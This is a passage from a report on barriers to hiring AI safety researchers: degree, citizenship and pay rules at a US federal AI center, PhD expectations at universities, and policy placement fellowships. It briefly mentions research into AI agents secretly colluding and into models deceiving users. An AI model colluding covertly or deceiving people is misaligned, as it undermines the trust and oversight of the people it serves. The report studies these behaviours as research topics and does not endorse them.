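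NIST replaces the 15 grades with five broad bands. In a code such as ZP-2210-IV, ZP stands for scientific and engineering professionals, 2210 is the occupational series and IV is the band. The center's job adverts treat GS-9 as equivalent to band II, GS-12 to band III and GS-14 to band IV. A band IV applicant therefore needs a year of work at GS-12 level, and a band V applicant a year at GS-14 level. "Equivalent" refers to the difficulty of the work, so someone who has never worked for the government can qualify.

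These codes can mislead applicants. In February 2026 the center advertised NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026) at a salary of $85,447 to $187,093. A job site that reposted the advert labelled it GS-9, with a base salary of $51,332 to $66,732, apparently because band III applicants needed experience at GS-9 level.

The center offered more for senior staff. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary range of $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist post in December 2025. The upper figure was the 2025 ceiling for most federal salaries, and the center could not exceed it without a special exemption. At $1.35 to the pound, it is almost the same as the £145,000 AISI pays its most senior researchers, though AISI reaches that figure by adding an allowance to a civil-service salary.

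### When a degree is compulsory

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, writes qualification standards, which set the minimum education or experience for a type of federal job. A 1944 law forbids OPM to set a minimum education requirement for jobs filled by competition, except for scientific, technical or professional jobs whose duties cannot be done without that education.

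OPM treats computer science as one of these exceptions. The minimum in OPM's *Computer Science Series 1550* is a "bachelor's degree in computer science or bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours" in mathematics, statistics and computer science combined. At least 15 of those hours must be in mathematics and statistics, including differential and integral calculus. Thirty hours is about a year of full-time study. A philosophy graduate who took eight relevant three-hour courses would have 24 hours and be ineligible.

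OPM (2007) revised the standard so that a computer science degree was enough by itself. Experience still cannot replace a degree, even for senior posts. The US Geological Survey, which also employs computer scientists, tells applicants that the degree rule applies at every grade.

Series 2210, for information technology specialists, is much more open. Applicants can qualify through education or experience, according to the OPM standard reproduced by FERC, the federal energy regulator. But at the grades the center usually advertised, education doesn't count. NIST told applicants for one research post that they could qualify only through specialised experience.

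Congress passed the Chance to Compete Act, signed in December 2024, to make federal hiring depend more on skill. The Act requires agencies to assess applicants' abilities directly instead of relying on self-ratings. It also requires OPM to review whether evidence justifies minimum education rules for scientific, technical and professional jobs. The 1550 rule is still in force. The Act's assessment provisions would have made little difference to the center because it didn't rank its applicants.

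### Seven adverts from 2025 and 2026

The table compares seven of the center's adverts.

| Post | Series | Degree | Evidence the center wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier assessment, technical staff | 2210 | None | AI research or building software systems, in a team |
| Agent security, engineer or scientist | 2210 | None | Expertise in any one of three areas |
| Biological AI evaluations | 2210 | None | Research on biological AI models, for example many publications |
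| Applied systems, research scientist | 2210 | None | Authorship of peer-reviewed papers |
| AI standards architect | 1550 | Bachelor's | Technical evaluations and drafting of reports |
| Cyber evaluations | 1550 | Bachelor's | Offensive hacking skill |
| Partnerships manager | 0101 | Social science degree, or experience | Negotiating agreements and running programmes |

The agent security post was the most open to community-trained researchers. NIST required expertise in only one of three areas: building systems that train or test AI models, deep learning or adversarial machine learning research, or finding and fixing security weaknesses.

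For the cyber post, NIST required the full 1550 education minimum as well as a year of advanced work in offensive hacking. A self-taught hacker without a degree could therefore have joined the agent security team but not the cyber team, although both look for weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's advert for a cyber security researcher listed no degree requirement. It is hard to see why this job in particular needed calculus, and the center could probably have advertised at least part of it under series 2210.

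NIST still expected academic work after it removed the degree rule. For the biology post, it gave "numerous relevant scientific publications" as an example of suitable research experience. At band V, the examples were highly cited publications and a widely used benchmark or model. NIST also asked applicants to the applied systems team for a record of peer-reviewed papers. People without a doctorate can publish, but they rarely have the years of paid research time that a doctorate provides.

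The partnerships post had the most flexible rule. NIST accepted a degree in a behavioural or social science, a mixture of study and experience, or four years of experience that gave equivalent knowledge. OPM could write a similar rule for computer science, since four years of professional programming is at least as easy to check as four years of self-taught social science. The objection is that series 1550 is meant for people who apply computing theory, which they may not learn from practical work.

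Applicants for Series 2210 jobs must show IT-related experience of attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. These requirements suit IT support better than research, but a researcher who leaves out customer service may fail to qualify. Officials give credit only for experience listed with its dates and hours. They also read only the first two pages of a résumé, so a long publication list is of little use if it pushes the job descriptions onto page three.

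### Direct hire and other exceptions

In an ordinary federal competition, officials rate the applicants, give eligible military veterans preference, and send the hiring manager a list of the best. The center instead used direct-hire authority, which lets agencies skip these steps in occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. NIST advertised the jobs publicly, checked applicants' minimum qualifications, and sent everyone who met them to the manager.

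This gives American managers more freedom than the AI Office has when it hires from an EPSO list, or than AISI's panels, which must choose on merit against published criteria. It is quick and lets a manager who understands the research recognise an unusual candidate, but it offers less protection against favouritism. Applicants who meet the minimum are not scored, so those who are rejected have no score to point to.

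The center also invited applicants to answer four narrative questions in their own words, without help from AI tools or a consultant. OPM introduced a standard set of such questions in May 2025, including one about how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The center did not require or score the answers. But a question about loyalty to an administration's programme does not belong in a merit-based application, and some applicants may have suspected that someone would read their answers.

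Several other routes avoid parts of the normal procedure:

- **Term appointments** last more than one year and normally no more than four. The center's appointments could be extended for up to four years without another competition. Applicants still had to meet the qualification standard.
- **Excepted appointments** are outside the competitive service. Agencies use them for jobs where ordinary examinations are impractical, and can set their own qualification requirements, so a good researcher without a degree could benefit.
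- **Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act** of 1970 bring in staff from universities, state and local governments, and certain non-profits for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. The person must normally have held a career post with the lender for at least 90 days, and student research assistants do not qualify.

A researcher on loan can remain employed and paid by the lender, with the two organisations sharing the cost. This could help someone whose non-profit hired them without a degree, if the non-profit is eligible, but not an independent researcher living on grants, who has no employer to lend them.

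NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offered guest-researcher arrangements. The applied systems team takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme for people with doctorates.

Some junior routes are stricter about degrees than the center's senior posts. Universities employ research associates for NIST through its Professional Research Experience Program. SURA, a university consortium, advertised a part-time post, *NIST PREP Research Associate in Computer Science and AI*, that required a bachelor's degree and paid $20 to $24 an hour, which would be $41,600 to $49,920 a year full-time. Morgan State University preferred a master's degree, or a bachelor's with professional experience, for someone to help write NIST's contributions to AI standards. A 22-year-old without a degree might therefore have to gain experience outside government before applying for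 a senior government post.

### Applicants A, B and C

Assume that all three are US citizens and that the center reopens the same jobs.

Applicant A, who has no degree, could apply for the agent security and frontier assessment posts. A's four years of paid safety work should include at least one year at GS-12 level, but a human resources official would have to agree. Band IV pay would start at around $120,000. A would be rejected for the standards and cyber posts before anyone considered the quality of A's work. The EU would not accept A even for a paralegal post in its AI Office.

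Applicant B would be eligible for the same 2210 posts. The center counted paid work, unpaid work and intensive training, so it would hardly matter whether B's fellowship was a job or a course. B's three-year degree could be a problem only in series 1550. If the degree came from a foreign university, B would need an evaluation of whether it matched an American bachelor's degree, which normally takes four years.

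Applicant C's PhD in machine learning could qualify C for the standards post as a band III computer scientist without any work experience. For the agent security post, the PhD would not count as education, but the research done for it might count as experience because unpaid work can count. Expertise in deep learning would be enough, so C would not need to have done safety research. If an official accepted the doctoral research, C could be a band IV IT specialist on a higher salary.

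### Citizenship

An executive order from 1976 generally limits jobs in the competitive service to US citizens and nationals. Agencies can make an exception when they cannot find a qualified citizen. The rules for jobs in the excepted service are looser. Congress also restricts the use of federal money to pay non-citizens, but exempts some groups, such as refugees and certain permanent residents.

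The center does not use this flexibility. It requires US citizenship for all its employees, as NIST generally does for federal and term appointments. Some guest researchers at NIST are foreign nationals, but they are not federal employees. A foreign scientist already working legally at a California AI company could not join the center's San Francisco office as an employee. AISI, by contrast, can sponsor visas for many of its technical staff.

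There are good reasons to limit some posts to citizens. The center evaluates models for national security purposes, and the person leading its chemical and biological evaluations needed access to highly restricted intelligence, according to a repost of the NIST advert. But the agent security team also writes public guidelines and studies weaknesses that outside academics study. If only the sensitive posts required citizenship, the center could recruit from a much larger group for the rest.

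### Dismissals, departures and a vacant directorship

In February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss large numbers of probationary employees, most of whom had been in their jobs for less than one or two years. These employees have few appeal rights. Press reports said about 500 NIST employees were at risk, including staff at the AI institute, which was barely a year old and had mostly recent hires. NIST appears to have dismissed far fewer. A federal judge later ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissals across government.

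New staff now have less job security. Employees used to pass probation unless their agency acted to remove them. Under an executive order of April 2025, their employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The center warned applicants that they might have to serve a year of probation, and that NIST could consider its own needs as well as their performance. A researcher who performs well could therefore lose the job if the agency's priorities change.

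The center's leaders have not lasted long either. The center hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, said the center still had no permanent director in November, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political influence over the center's findings, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and money. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White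 House.

The center's budget would limit hiring even if its leadership were stable. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. If it spent all of that on salaries in the December 2025 range, it could pay 51 to 82 people, with nothing left for pensions or computing. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in June 2026.

### Tech Force and the Super Intelligence Force

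The administration has begun recruiting technologists again, mostly outside the center. OPM's Tech Force places engineers in federal agencies for two years. It had brought in about 500 by mid-November 2026, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, OPM's director, plans tracks for individual departments. A Commerce Department track could send engineers to the center, but a programme for software engineers may not attract people who can design good evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

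OPM also wants at least 33% of the government's outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Most of the center's adverts were for bands IV and V. Young safety researchers can meet band IV's experience requirement, which is one year at the right level, but few will have led technical teams, as band V often requires.

Kupor promoted federal jobs on a tour of universities and conservative media in autumn 2026. He said he wanted more people like Edward Coristine, a 20-year-old who had worked for the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers*. Traci DiMartini, a former federal personnel chief, saw the campaign as an appeal to white Christian nationalists. Whatever Kupor intended, recruiting through partisan broadcasters reaches one political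 audience better than another, which fits poorly with open competition. His agency also maintains the rule that stops a talented 20-year-old without a degree from becoming a federal computer scientist.

Kupor is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counted from the announcement, that deadline is 1 February 2027. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor discussed company testing, outside audits and government checks on safety claims, but not recruitment. The force is unlikely to hire many researchers itself because it is not an AI research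 laboratory. But if it recommends that officials independently check companies' claims, someone will have to employ people to do so.

### Which barrier excludes the most people

The degree rule probably excludes the fewest applicants. About 2% of applicants to MATS's ninth cohort had no college education, and only two of the center's seven adverts, both for series 1550 posts, required a degree. The 1550 rule also excludes graduates without enough mathematics or computing, but many of them could apply under series 2210.

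The citizenship rule almost certainly excludes more people than a degree requirement. If only one in ten of those MATS applicants lacked US citizenship, the rule would exclude five times as many of them as a simple degree requirement. The true share is probably higher, since the field recruits internationally. Experience and published work cannot substitute for citizenship, and the center has no equivalent of series 2210 for foreign researchers.

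The effects of pay and job insecurity are harder to measure because they discourage candidates. A salary near $195,000 is good by most standards, but the strongest candidates can earn far more at an AI company. Insecurity affects a wider group, including people who would accept lower pay for public service. It also makes other rules worse, because a foreign researcher who waits years for citizenship, or a manager who spends months persuading personnel officials to accept an unusual CV, gets little in return if the job can end after a year.

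The halt in publishing is an additional risk for community-trained researchers. Many got their first jobs through papers and code that employers could read. If they lose a post at the center after a year of unpublished work, they may have little new to show the next employer.

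## Universities: the PhD for faculty posts and the research posts beside them

Universities expect their researchers to publish, so a university job can give someone the public record that staff at the American center now find hard to build. But universities usually want applicants to have a PhD first.

The PhD requirement is strictest for faculty posts. Lecturers and professors teach, supervise students and run their own research. Their jobs are either permanent or tenure-track, meaning they become permanent if the person passes a review after some years. Grants usually fund research-track posts, which are separate from faculty posts and rarely lead to tenure, but some are open to people with only a master's or bachelor's degree.

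### Why a professor needs a PhD

No general law in Britain or the United States requires professors to have a PhD. German state laws come closer, generally requiring professors to have shown research ability, "as a rule" through a doctorate. Elsewhere the written requirement is usually in the advert. The University of Amsterdam's *Assistant Professor of Natural Language Processing*, for which applications closed on 7 October 2026, covers AI alignment among other topics and requires a PhD in a relevant field. The new professor has up to two years to gain the Dutch teaching qualification but needs the PhD at the start. For a professorship in data science, UC San Diego also accepted doctoral students who had been admitted to candidacy, the stage at which usually only the thesis remains.

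Custom matters more once applications arrive. A committee of professors reads them, interviews a few people and recommends one. If the advert allows "equivalent experience", the committee decides what that means, without a scale like the EU's for how many years of work equal a doctorate. Most members have a PhD and know how to compare theses and conference papers, but they may have no practice in judging a fellowship project or a collection of evaluation code.

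References also favour people with doctorates. UC San Diego had a written rule requiring letters of support at the first stage of review. By custom, the most useful letters come from established professors who can compare the candidate with other researchers. A doctoral student has a supervisor who can write one. A community-trained researcher may have worked mainly with people at non-profits, whose names mean little to the committee. A fellowship mentor who is also a professor could help.

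Departments have a practical reason to want professors with doctorates, since a professor who could not supervise doctoral students would leave that work to colleagues. Under Dutch law, only full professors and, since 2017, other staff with doctorates whom the university approves can take formal responsibility for a doctorate. In Britain and the United States, each university sets its own rules, and many want a main supervisor to have a doctorate or comparable research experience.

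### Who may lead a grant

Universities also want professors who can win grants, which pay for students, staff and computing. Every grant has a principal investigator or project lead who is responsible for the research. Funders' written rules on who can take this role vary more than common practice suggests.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, generally no longer requires applicants to have a PhD. Its *Individual eligibility* guidance, updated in May 2026, bases eligibility on capability "rather than formal qualifications" and names people without a PhD among those who can apply. In earlier guidance, UKRI told applicants that a project lead might need "a PhD or equivalent qualification".

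A project lead must also normally live in the UK and have a contract with an eligible organisation that lasts at least until the grant ends. An ongoing formal relationship, such as an honorary post, can replace the contract if the person can work as an employee would. UKRI's *Roles in funding applications* lets people apply before they work for the host organisation if the host supports them. A self-taught researcher could therefore qualify, but would first need a university's support.

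These conditions are hard to meet for people on short contracts. If a researcher's contract ends in December 2027 and they want to lead a three-year project starting in January 2027, the university would have to promise two more years of employment before it knew whether the application would succeed.

Individual schemes can be stricter. Guidance for UKRI's *New Investigator Award*, which funds engineering and physical sciences, required project leads to be lecturers or equivalent. UKRI's *Check if you're eligible for funding*, which covers particle physics, astronomy and related fields, allows postdocs who cannot apply themselves to be named as co-applicants if they contributed substantially. The University of Oxford's *EPSRC IAA Eligibility* describes an internal scheme that bars anyone who needs the grant to pay their own salary from being principal investigator, a rule most likely to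 affect researchers on grant money.

Fellowships for early-career researchers often require a PhD. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Eligibility criteria (2026/27 round)* states that applicants for its research fellowships must have one. The US National Science Foundation's CAREER award requires a doctorate and a tenure-track post or its equivalent, and the European Research Council's Starting Grants count an applicant's career from the date of their PhD. The Council's Advanced Grants, which are larger and meant for senior researchers, depend on a ten-year record instead, so somebody without a doctorate could be eligible for one.

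### Eight adverts

The adverts in the next two tables come from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Besides the Amsterdam post, the only professorial-line job is the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026). A job site for veterans reposted UC Berkeley's advert for an *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The University of Oxford advertised three of the posts. The *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) was to work on systems that keep learning after release. The *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026) was to find failures such as secret collusion between AI agents. The *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) was in the group led by Yarin Gal, the former research director of AISI.

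The Alan Turing Institute, a national institute and not a university, required eligibility for Developed Vetting for its *AI Security Research Engineer* post (2026). Brown University's *Positions/Jobs* listed two professorships of the practice in AI generally, not AI safety. Faculty with this title are hired mainly to teach from professional experience.

| Post | Degree | Experience accepted instead | Contract | Annual pay |
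|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, lecturer | PhD | Yes | Permanent | £46,049–£56,535 |
| Amsterdam, assistant professor | PhD | No | 18 months, then permanent after a good assessment | About €68,700–€93,300, with allowances |
| Berkeley, research scientist | PhD or foreign equivalent | No | One year, extendable | $124,200–$156,000 |
| Oxford, senior researcher | PhD | No | One year, possibly two | £49,119–£58,265 |
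| Oxford, postdoc | PhD, or thesis submitted | No | To December 2027 | £39,424–£47,779 |
| Oxford, research assistant | Master's, or close to completion | No | To October 2027 | £35,681–£39,424 |
| Turing, research engineer | PhD desirable | Yes | Permanent | £45,505–£51,241 |
| Brown, professor of the practice | PhD or master's | No | Three years, renewable | Not listed |

Of the two professorial-line employers, only York accepts experience in place of a PhD. Its research group has worked for nearly four decades on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The group has long-standing links with companies such as Rolls-Royce, so it is used to people who learned about safety in industry. Applicants must know safety analysis, an engineering discipline that alignment fellowships don't usually teach. An alignment researcher could apply,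 but a railway safety engineer might fit the job better.

At Berkeley, "equivalent" means a degree from another country, so experience does not count. The Alan Turing Institute relaxed its requirement depending on the job. It asked for "a PhD or equivalent experience" for the post described in *AI Security Research Scientist*, but accepted either professional experience or qualifications for the engineer.

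A PhD adds little to pay within the same university. Oxford's postdoc starts on £39,424, about 10% more than its research assistant but £6,081 less than the Turing's engineer, who may not have a PhD. Anthropic, an AI company, advertised a technical post at £250,000 to £270,000, more than four times York's top salary. It asked for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent and told candidates they did not need formal education credentials. High pay therefore can't explain why universities ask for more education than companies do.

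Universities can instead offer the freedom to choose a research question and build a group around it. The next table combines the adverts with the funding rules above to show which posts provide this independence.

| Post | Leading a grant | Supervising students |
|---|---|---|
| York, lecturer | Yes, with a permanent contract | Normally part of the job |
| Amsterdam, assistant professor | Normally yes | Yes, but formal responsibility for a doctorate needs approval |
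| Berkeley, research scientist | Depends on the university and funder | Mentors PhD students |
| Oxford, senior researcher | Only if the contract outlasts the grant | Not mentioned in the advert |
| Oxford, postdoc | Only if the contract outlasts the grant | Helps supervise student projects |
| Oxford, research assistant | Unlikely | Not mentioned in the advert |
| Turing, research engineer | Not excluded by UKRI, but not part of the job | Not mentioned in the advert |
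| Brown, professor of the practice | Research is optional | Advises students |

The Berkeley scientist does much of a professor's work, including leading several projects, setting research directions and mentoring PhD students, but the contract lasts one year and can continue only if there is money. Oxford's postdoc also depends on funding, in its case from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Such posts let universities hire safety researchers without waiting for a professor to retire, but the researchers could lose their jobs if the funder's priorities change.

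### Where professors earned their PhDs

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 295,089 tenured and tenure-track faculty at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020, of whom 92.7% had a doctorate. Many of the exceptions were in the arts, where 67% of theatre faculty and 44% of art historians had no doctorate. Only 1% of social science faculty lacked one.

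Among faculty with American doctorates, 80% earned them at 20.4% of the universities, or about 79 of 387. Eight universities trained a fifth of these faculty, and five (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) trained 13.8%.

Wapman and colleagues then drew a network with an arrow from the university that trained each professor to the one that employed them. They used an algorithm to rank universities by hiring alone, so that a department ranks highly if other highly ranked departments hire its graduates. In mathematics and computing, only 13% of faculty worked at a university ranked above the one that trained them. *Where are GIScience Faculty Hired from?* (2025), a study of hiring in geographic information science, cites the same research and gives a figure of 12% for computer science alone.

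Large universities train and hire more people, so some hierarchy would appear by chance. To test this, the researchers randomly rewired each network 1,000 times, keeping each university's numbers of hires and placed graduates the same. The real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the random ones in 94 of 107 fields. Differences also grew after hiring, because faculty who trained at universities that produce few professors were nearly twice as likely to leave in a given year.

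Later work on computer science found a similar pattern. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) found that faculty in top-ranked departments are the most central in the network of coauthors, meaning that fewer links separate them from everyone else. That probably helps their students, because a recommendation letter carries more weight when the hiring committee has worked with its writer. The pattern also appears in China. *Decoding University Hierarchy and Prestige in China through Domestic Ph.D. Hiring Network* (2024) measured how unevenly Chinese universities train each other's faculty, on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one university trains everybody). The figure rose from 0.63 to 0.76 over time, compared with Wapman and colleagues' figure of 0.75 for the United States. The Chinese data cover many fields, with about 17% of the faculty in computer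 science.

The hiring data do not show that committees choose the wrong people. Leading departments may admit stronger students and train them better, or committees may rely on a famous name instead of reading candidates' work closely, and the data cannot distinguish these explanations. The second seems more likely to matter in AI safety than in older subjects, because few departments have enough specialists to judge a candidate's safety research directly. Wapman and colleagues warn against using their averages to predict individual outcomes, which vary a great deal.

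### Leading research without a PhD

A few people have led academic computing or AI research without a doctorate. Edward Fredkin, for example, left the California Institute of Technology without a degree, worked with computers in the US Air Force and founded a successful computer company. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, helped bring him to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Fredkin became a professor. From 1971 to 1974 he directed Project MAC, the university's main computing laboratory.

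In Britain, Tony Hoare and Robin Milner became professors of computer science without a PhD, and both later won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. They began when universities were only starting to teach the subject, so committees could not easily require a doctorate in it. AI safety is at a similar stage, but hiring committees can choose among many people with PhDs in machine learning.

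Jeremy Howard, a more recent case, has a bachelor's degree in philosophy and had founded companies before he became a research scientist at the University of San Francisco. In 2018 he and Sebastian Ruder published an influential method for adapting a language model to new tasks. The University of Queensland later made him an honorary professor. Like Fredkin, Howard had succeeded outside universities first, and his university titles did not depend on an ordinary tenure-track competition. In Britain, an honorary post can now make somebody eligible to lead a UKRI grant.

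Purdue University's *Professor of Engineering Practice* defines the title as a post off the tenure track for somebody with extensive professional experience, but some universities also require a graduate degree for posts of this kind. Brown requires at least a master's. The University of Maryland's *Lecturer, Senior Lecturer, Assistant or Associate Clinical Professor* required a master's and preferred a PhD, and the University of Houston required a PhD or equivalent for a professorship of practice in AI. A self-taught engineer with a bachelor's degree and ten years' experience would not meet the stated requirement at any of the three.

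### What a PhD adds to safety research

The best argument for the PhD is that research is hard to learn quickly. In a study of whether a model deceives its users, for example, the prompt may suggest the answer, the sample may be too small, or the model may be wrong without deceiving anyone. Doctoral students spend years making such mistakes in their own studies and having supervisors and reviewers point them out. This may be why several employers in the 80,000 Hours survey did not think a course or fellowship was enough for technical research.

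A PhD also tests independence. In a fellowship of a few months, the mentor often chooses the research question. Doctoral students have more time to find out that their first idea was wrong and replace it, which professors have to do for themselves and their students. Through peer review, people outside the student's circle also check the work, which is valuable in such a small field.

However, these points support research experience more than the degree itself. People with PhDs may do better research because of the training, or because people who were already good at research chose to get one. A fair test would compare similar people with and without PhDs, but no published study appears to have done this for AI safety.

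If a British researcher could start at AISI on £85,000 a year but took a four-year PhD instead, on UKRI's 2025–26 minimum stipend of £20,780, they would receive about £257,000 less over the four years, before tax and ignoring pay rises. If they then became an Oxford postdoc at the bottom of the scale, they would earn less than half the AISI salary. The delay also matters because an employer can change a lot during a PhD. Someone who started a four-year PhD when Britain opened its AI safety institute in November 2023 would finish in late 2027, after the institute had changed its name, its department and most of its leaders.

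Academic publishing can also suit safety work badly. Peer review takes months, and by then a test of one company's model may describe a product that nobody uses. Conferences tend to prefer new methods to the careful repetitions of old tests that regulators need. Researchers may also have to keep findings about weapons or hacking secret, so committees can't consider them when judging candidates. Some employers have adapted. For its senior researcher post, Oxford accepted publications at "established AI safety venues and workshops" as well as the main machine-learning conferences, while Amsterdam wanted publications in renowned international journals or conferences.

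The case for a strict PhD rule is therefore strongest for professors, who supervise doctorates and set a group's direction. It is weaker for research-track staff who work under somebody else, and weakest for engineers. Even for professors, York's wording keeps most of the rule's benefit, because a committee can demand evidence of independent research without rejecting people who gained that experience outside a PhD, although it must then take time to judge the evidence.

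### Applicants A, B and C at a university

Applicant A, who has no degree, could apply to York and the Turing Institute. A could argue that four years of paid safety work, about the length of a PhD, was equivalent to one, but would probably compete with people whose doctorates the committee could assess more easily. UKRI's rules would let A lead a grant if a university offered a long enough contract or an honorary post. Oxford would probably turn A down as a research assistant, because it expected a master's degree for that job. The usual route to a PhD requires a first degree, so if A started one in autumn 2027, A would finish the PhD around 2034.

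Applicant B has the same two openings as A and one more. For its *Assistant Specialist* post, UC Berkeley required only a bachelor's degree and ideally wanted some familiarity with the alignment literature, though it preferred people interested in science communication and policy. B's three years of research would not count towards the degree Oxford expected of its research assistant. A British university might still admit B directly to a PhD, which B could finish by 2031.

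Applicant C meets the degree requirement for all eight posts, and Berkeley did not require previous safety research. Oxford's senior post requires experience in interpretability, model evaluation, continual learning or AI safety, and many machine-learning doctorates include some evaluation work. York would be harder because C would have to know safety analysis. C's main problem would be competing with many other people with PhDs, and which university awarded C's PhD could matter as much as the thesis. C could not get the Turing's engineering post, which does not require a PhD, because C has lived in Britain for only a year.

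## Placement fellowships as a route into government AI policy

A placement fellowship gives someone a temporary post in a government office without a civil-service competition. An outside organisation, usually a non-profit or a scientific society, selects and pays the fellows, and the host office directs their work. Most placements are in policy, so fellows brief politicians, prepare hearings and draft bills, but rarely test AI models.

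Placement fellowships help people whom employers find risky to hire. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot described recruiting for a think tank at Georgetown University. He met people who knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, and it was usually safer to hire a policy specialist and teach them the basics of AI. He later founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains such people and pays for their first year or two at a host organization. The host can see how they work before deciding whether to spend its own money on them.

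TechCongress, which places technologists only in Congress, began for a similar reason. Its founder, Travis Moore, had struggled to find experts on technical questions while working for a Democratic member of the House, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

### From application to placement

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's latest call, for fellows starting in 2027. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers within about three months, by the end of November. Candidates answer written questions, have interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references.

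The new fellows then train part-time online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach possible hosts, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Most start work in the summer, about ten months after the application deadline. This is hardly faster than a government hiring competition, although fellows can keep their current jobs during the training. Horizon also runs a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in federal offices as soon as possible.

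TechCongress has a shorter selection process, which takes eight to ten weeks according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants send a résumé, two essays and a technology policy memo, and the best applicants have two interviews, one of 20 minutes and one of 45. Fellows spend their first three weeks in Washington on orientation and the next three finding a congressional office to work in.

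The table combines Horizon's call with the 2027 advert from TechCongress (2026).

| Level | Experience | Host | Length | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Usually under 3 years, no PhD | Think tanks only | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Horizon fellow | Usually 3 years or more, or a PhD | Federal agencies, Congress or think tanks | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow | Usually 12 years or more, with leadership | Federal agencies, Congress or think tanks | 12 months | $190,000 or more |
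| TechCongress fellow | 2 to 6 years | Congress | 10 months | $78,000 |
| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 years or more | Congress | 12 months | $100,600 |

Horizon may renew a fellowship for a second term, and it adds $17,000 a year for benefits. TechCongress's early-career fellows earn about $65,000 over their ten months.

Horizon's pay has risen quickly. In 2023 most of its fellows earned $105,000, and Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the programme attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The new senior level pays almost $195,200, the top of the American center's salary range, so some senior fellows will probably have to take a pay cut to stay in government.

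Neither advert gives the number of applicants, so candidates cannot estimate their chances as they could in the EU's data science competition. In early 2026, Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate* reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 people in training. TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for the following year (TechCongress, 2025). It placed 15 that following year, and has placed about 140 over 11 years.

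### How a placement becomes a job

A fellow can work alongside government staff for a year without being a government employee. TechCongress's fellows report to a senior staffer and follow the office's rules, but TechCongress pays them. Federal agencies can take fellows on loan from a non-profit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so the agencies do not have to fit them into an occupational series with its own degree requirement.

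That freedom ends with the fellowship. A congressional office can offer the fellow a job without an open competition, because members of Congress choose their own staff, but a federal agency normally has to follow its usual hiring rules. A fellow without a degree still could not become a federal computer scientist, though a year of advanced work in an agency could count as the specialised experience that other job series require.

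Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. Policy roles can include think tank jobs, so the share now in government must be lower. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy.

These figures don't show how much difference the fellowships made, because the programmes choose people who already want such careers. Lars Erik Schonander, for example, was briefing congressional staff for a think tank before TechCongress placed him with the Senate Small Business Committee. Victoria Houed's path changed more, because she applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection but joined the House Speaker's office and later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department.

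Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and all of them said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge advises donors and was recommending Horizon to them, and people who have just received a fellowship are likely to speak well of it.

### Degree rules

Some older and government-run fellowships have much stricter education rules than Horizon. The best known are the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which have brought scientists to Washington since 1973. The table compares education rules at six programmes.

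| Programme | Run by | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Non-profit | No minimum degree |
| TechCongress | Non-profit | Technical degree or coding bootcamp, with some flexibility |
| AAAS policy fellowships | Scientific society | Doctorate, or master's in engineering with three years' experience |
| Mirzayan fellowship | National Academies | Highest degree in the field, usually a doctorate or professional degree |
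| McCain fellowship | Defense Department | Graduate degree |
| Presidential Management Fellows | OPM | Graduate degree |

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, generally reject applicants with only a master's degree unless that is the highest degree in their field. The McCain programme lets current students apply if they will finish a graduate degree within six months of starting work, according to Washington Headquarters Services' *Application Requirements*.

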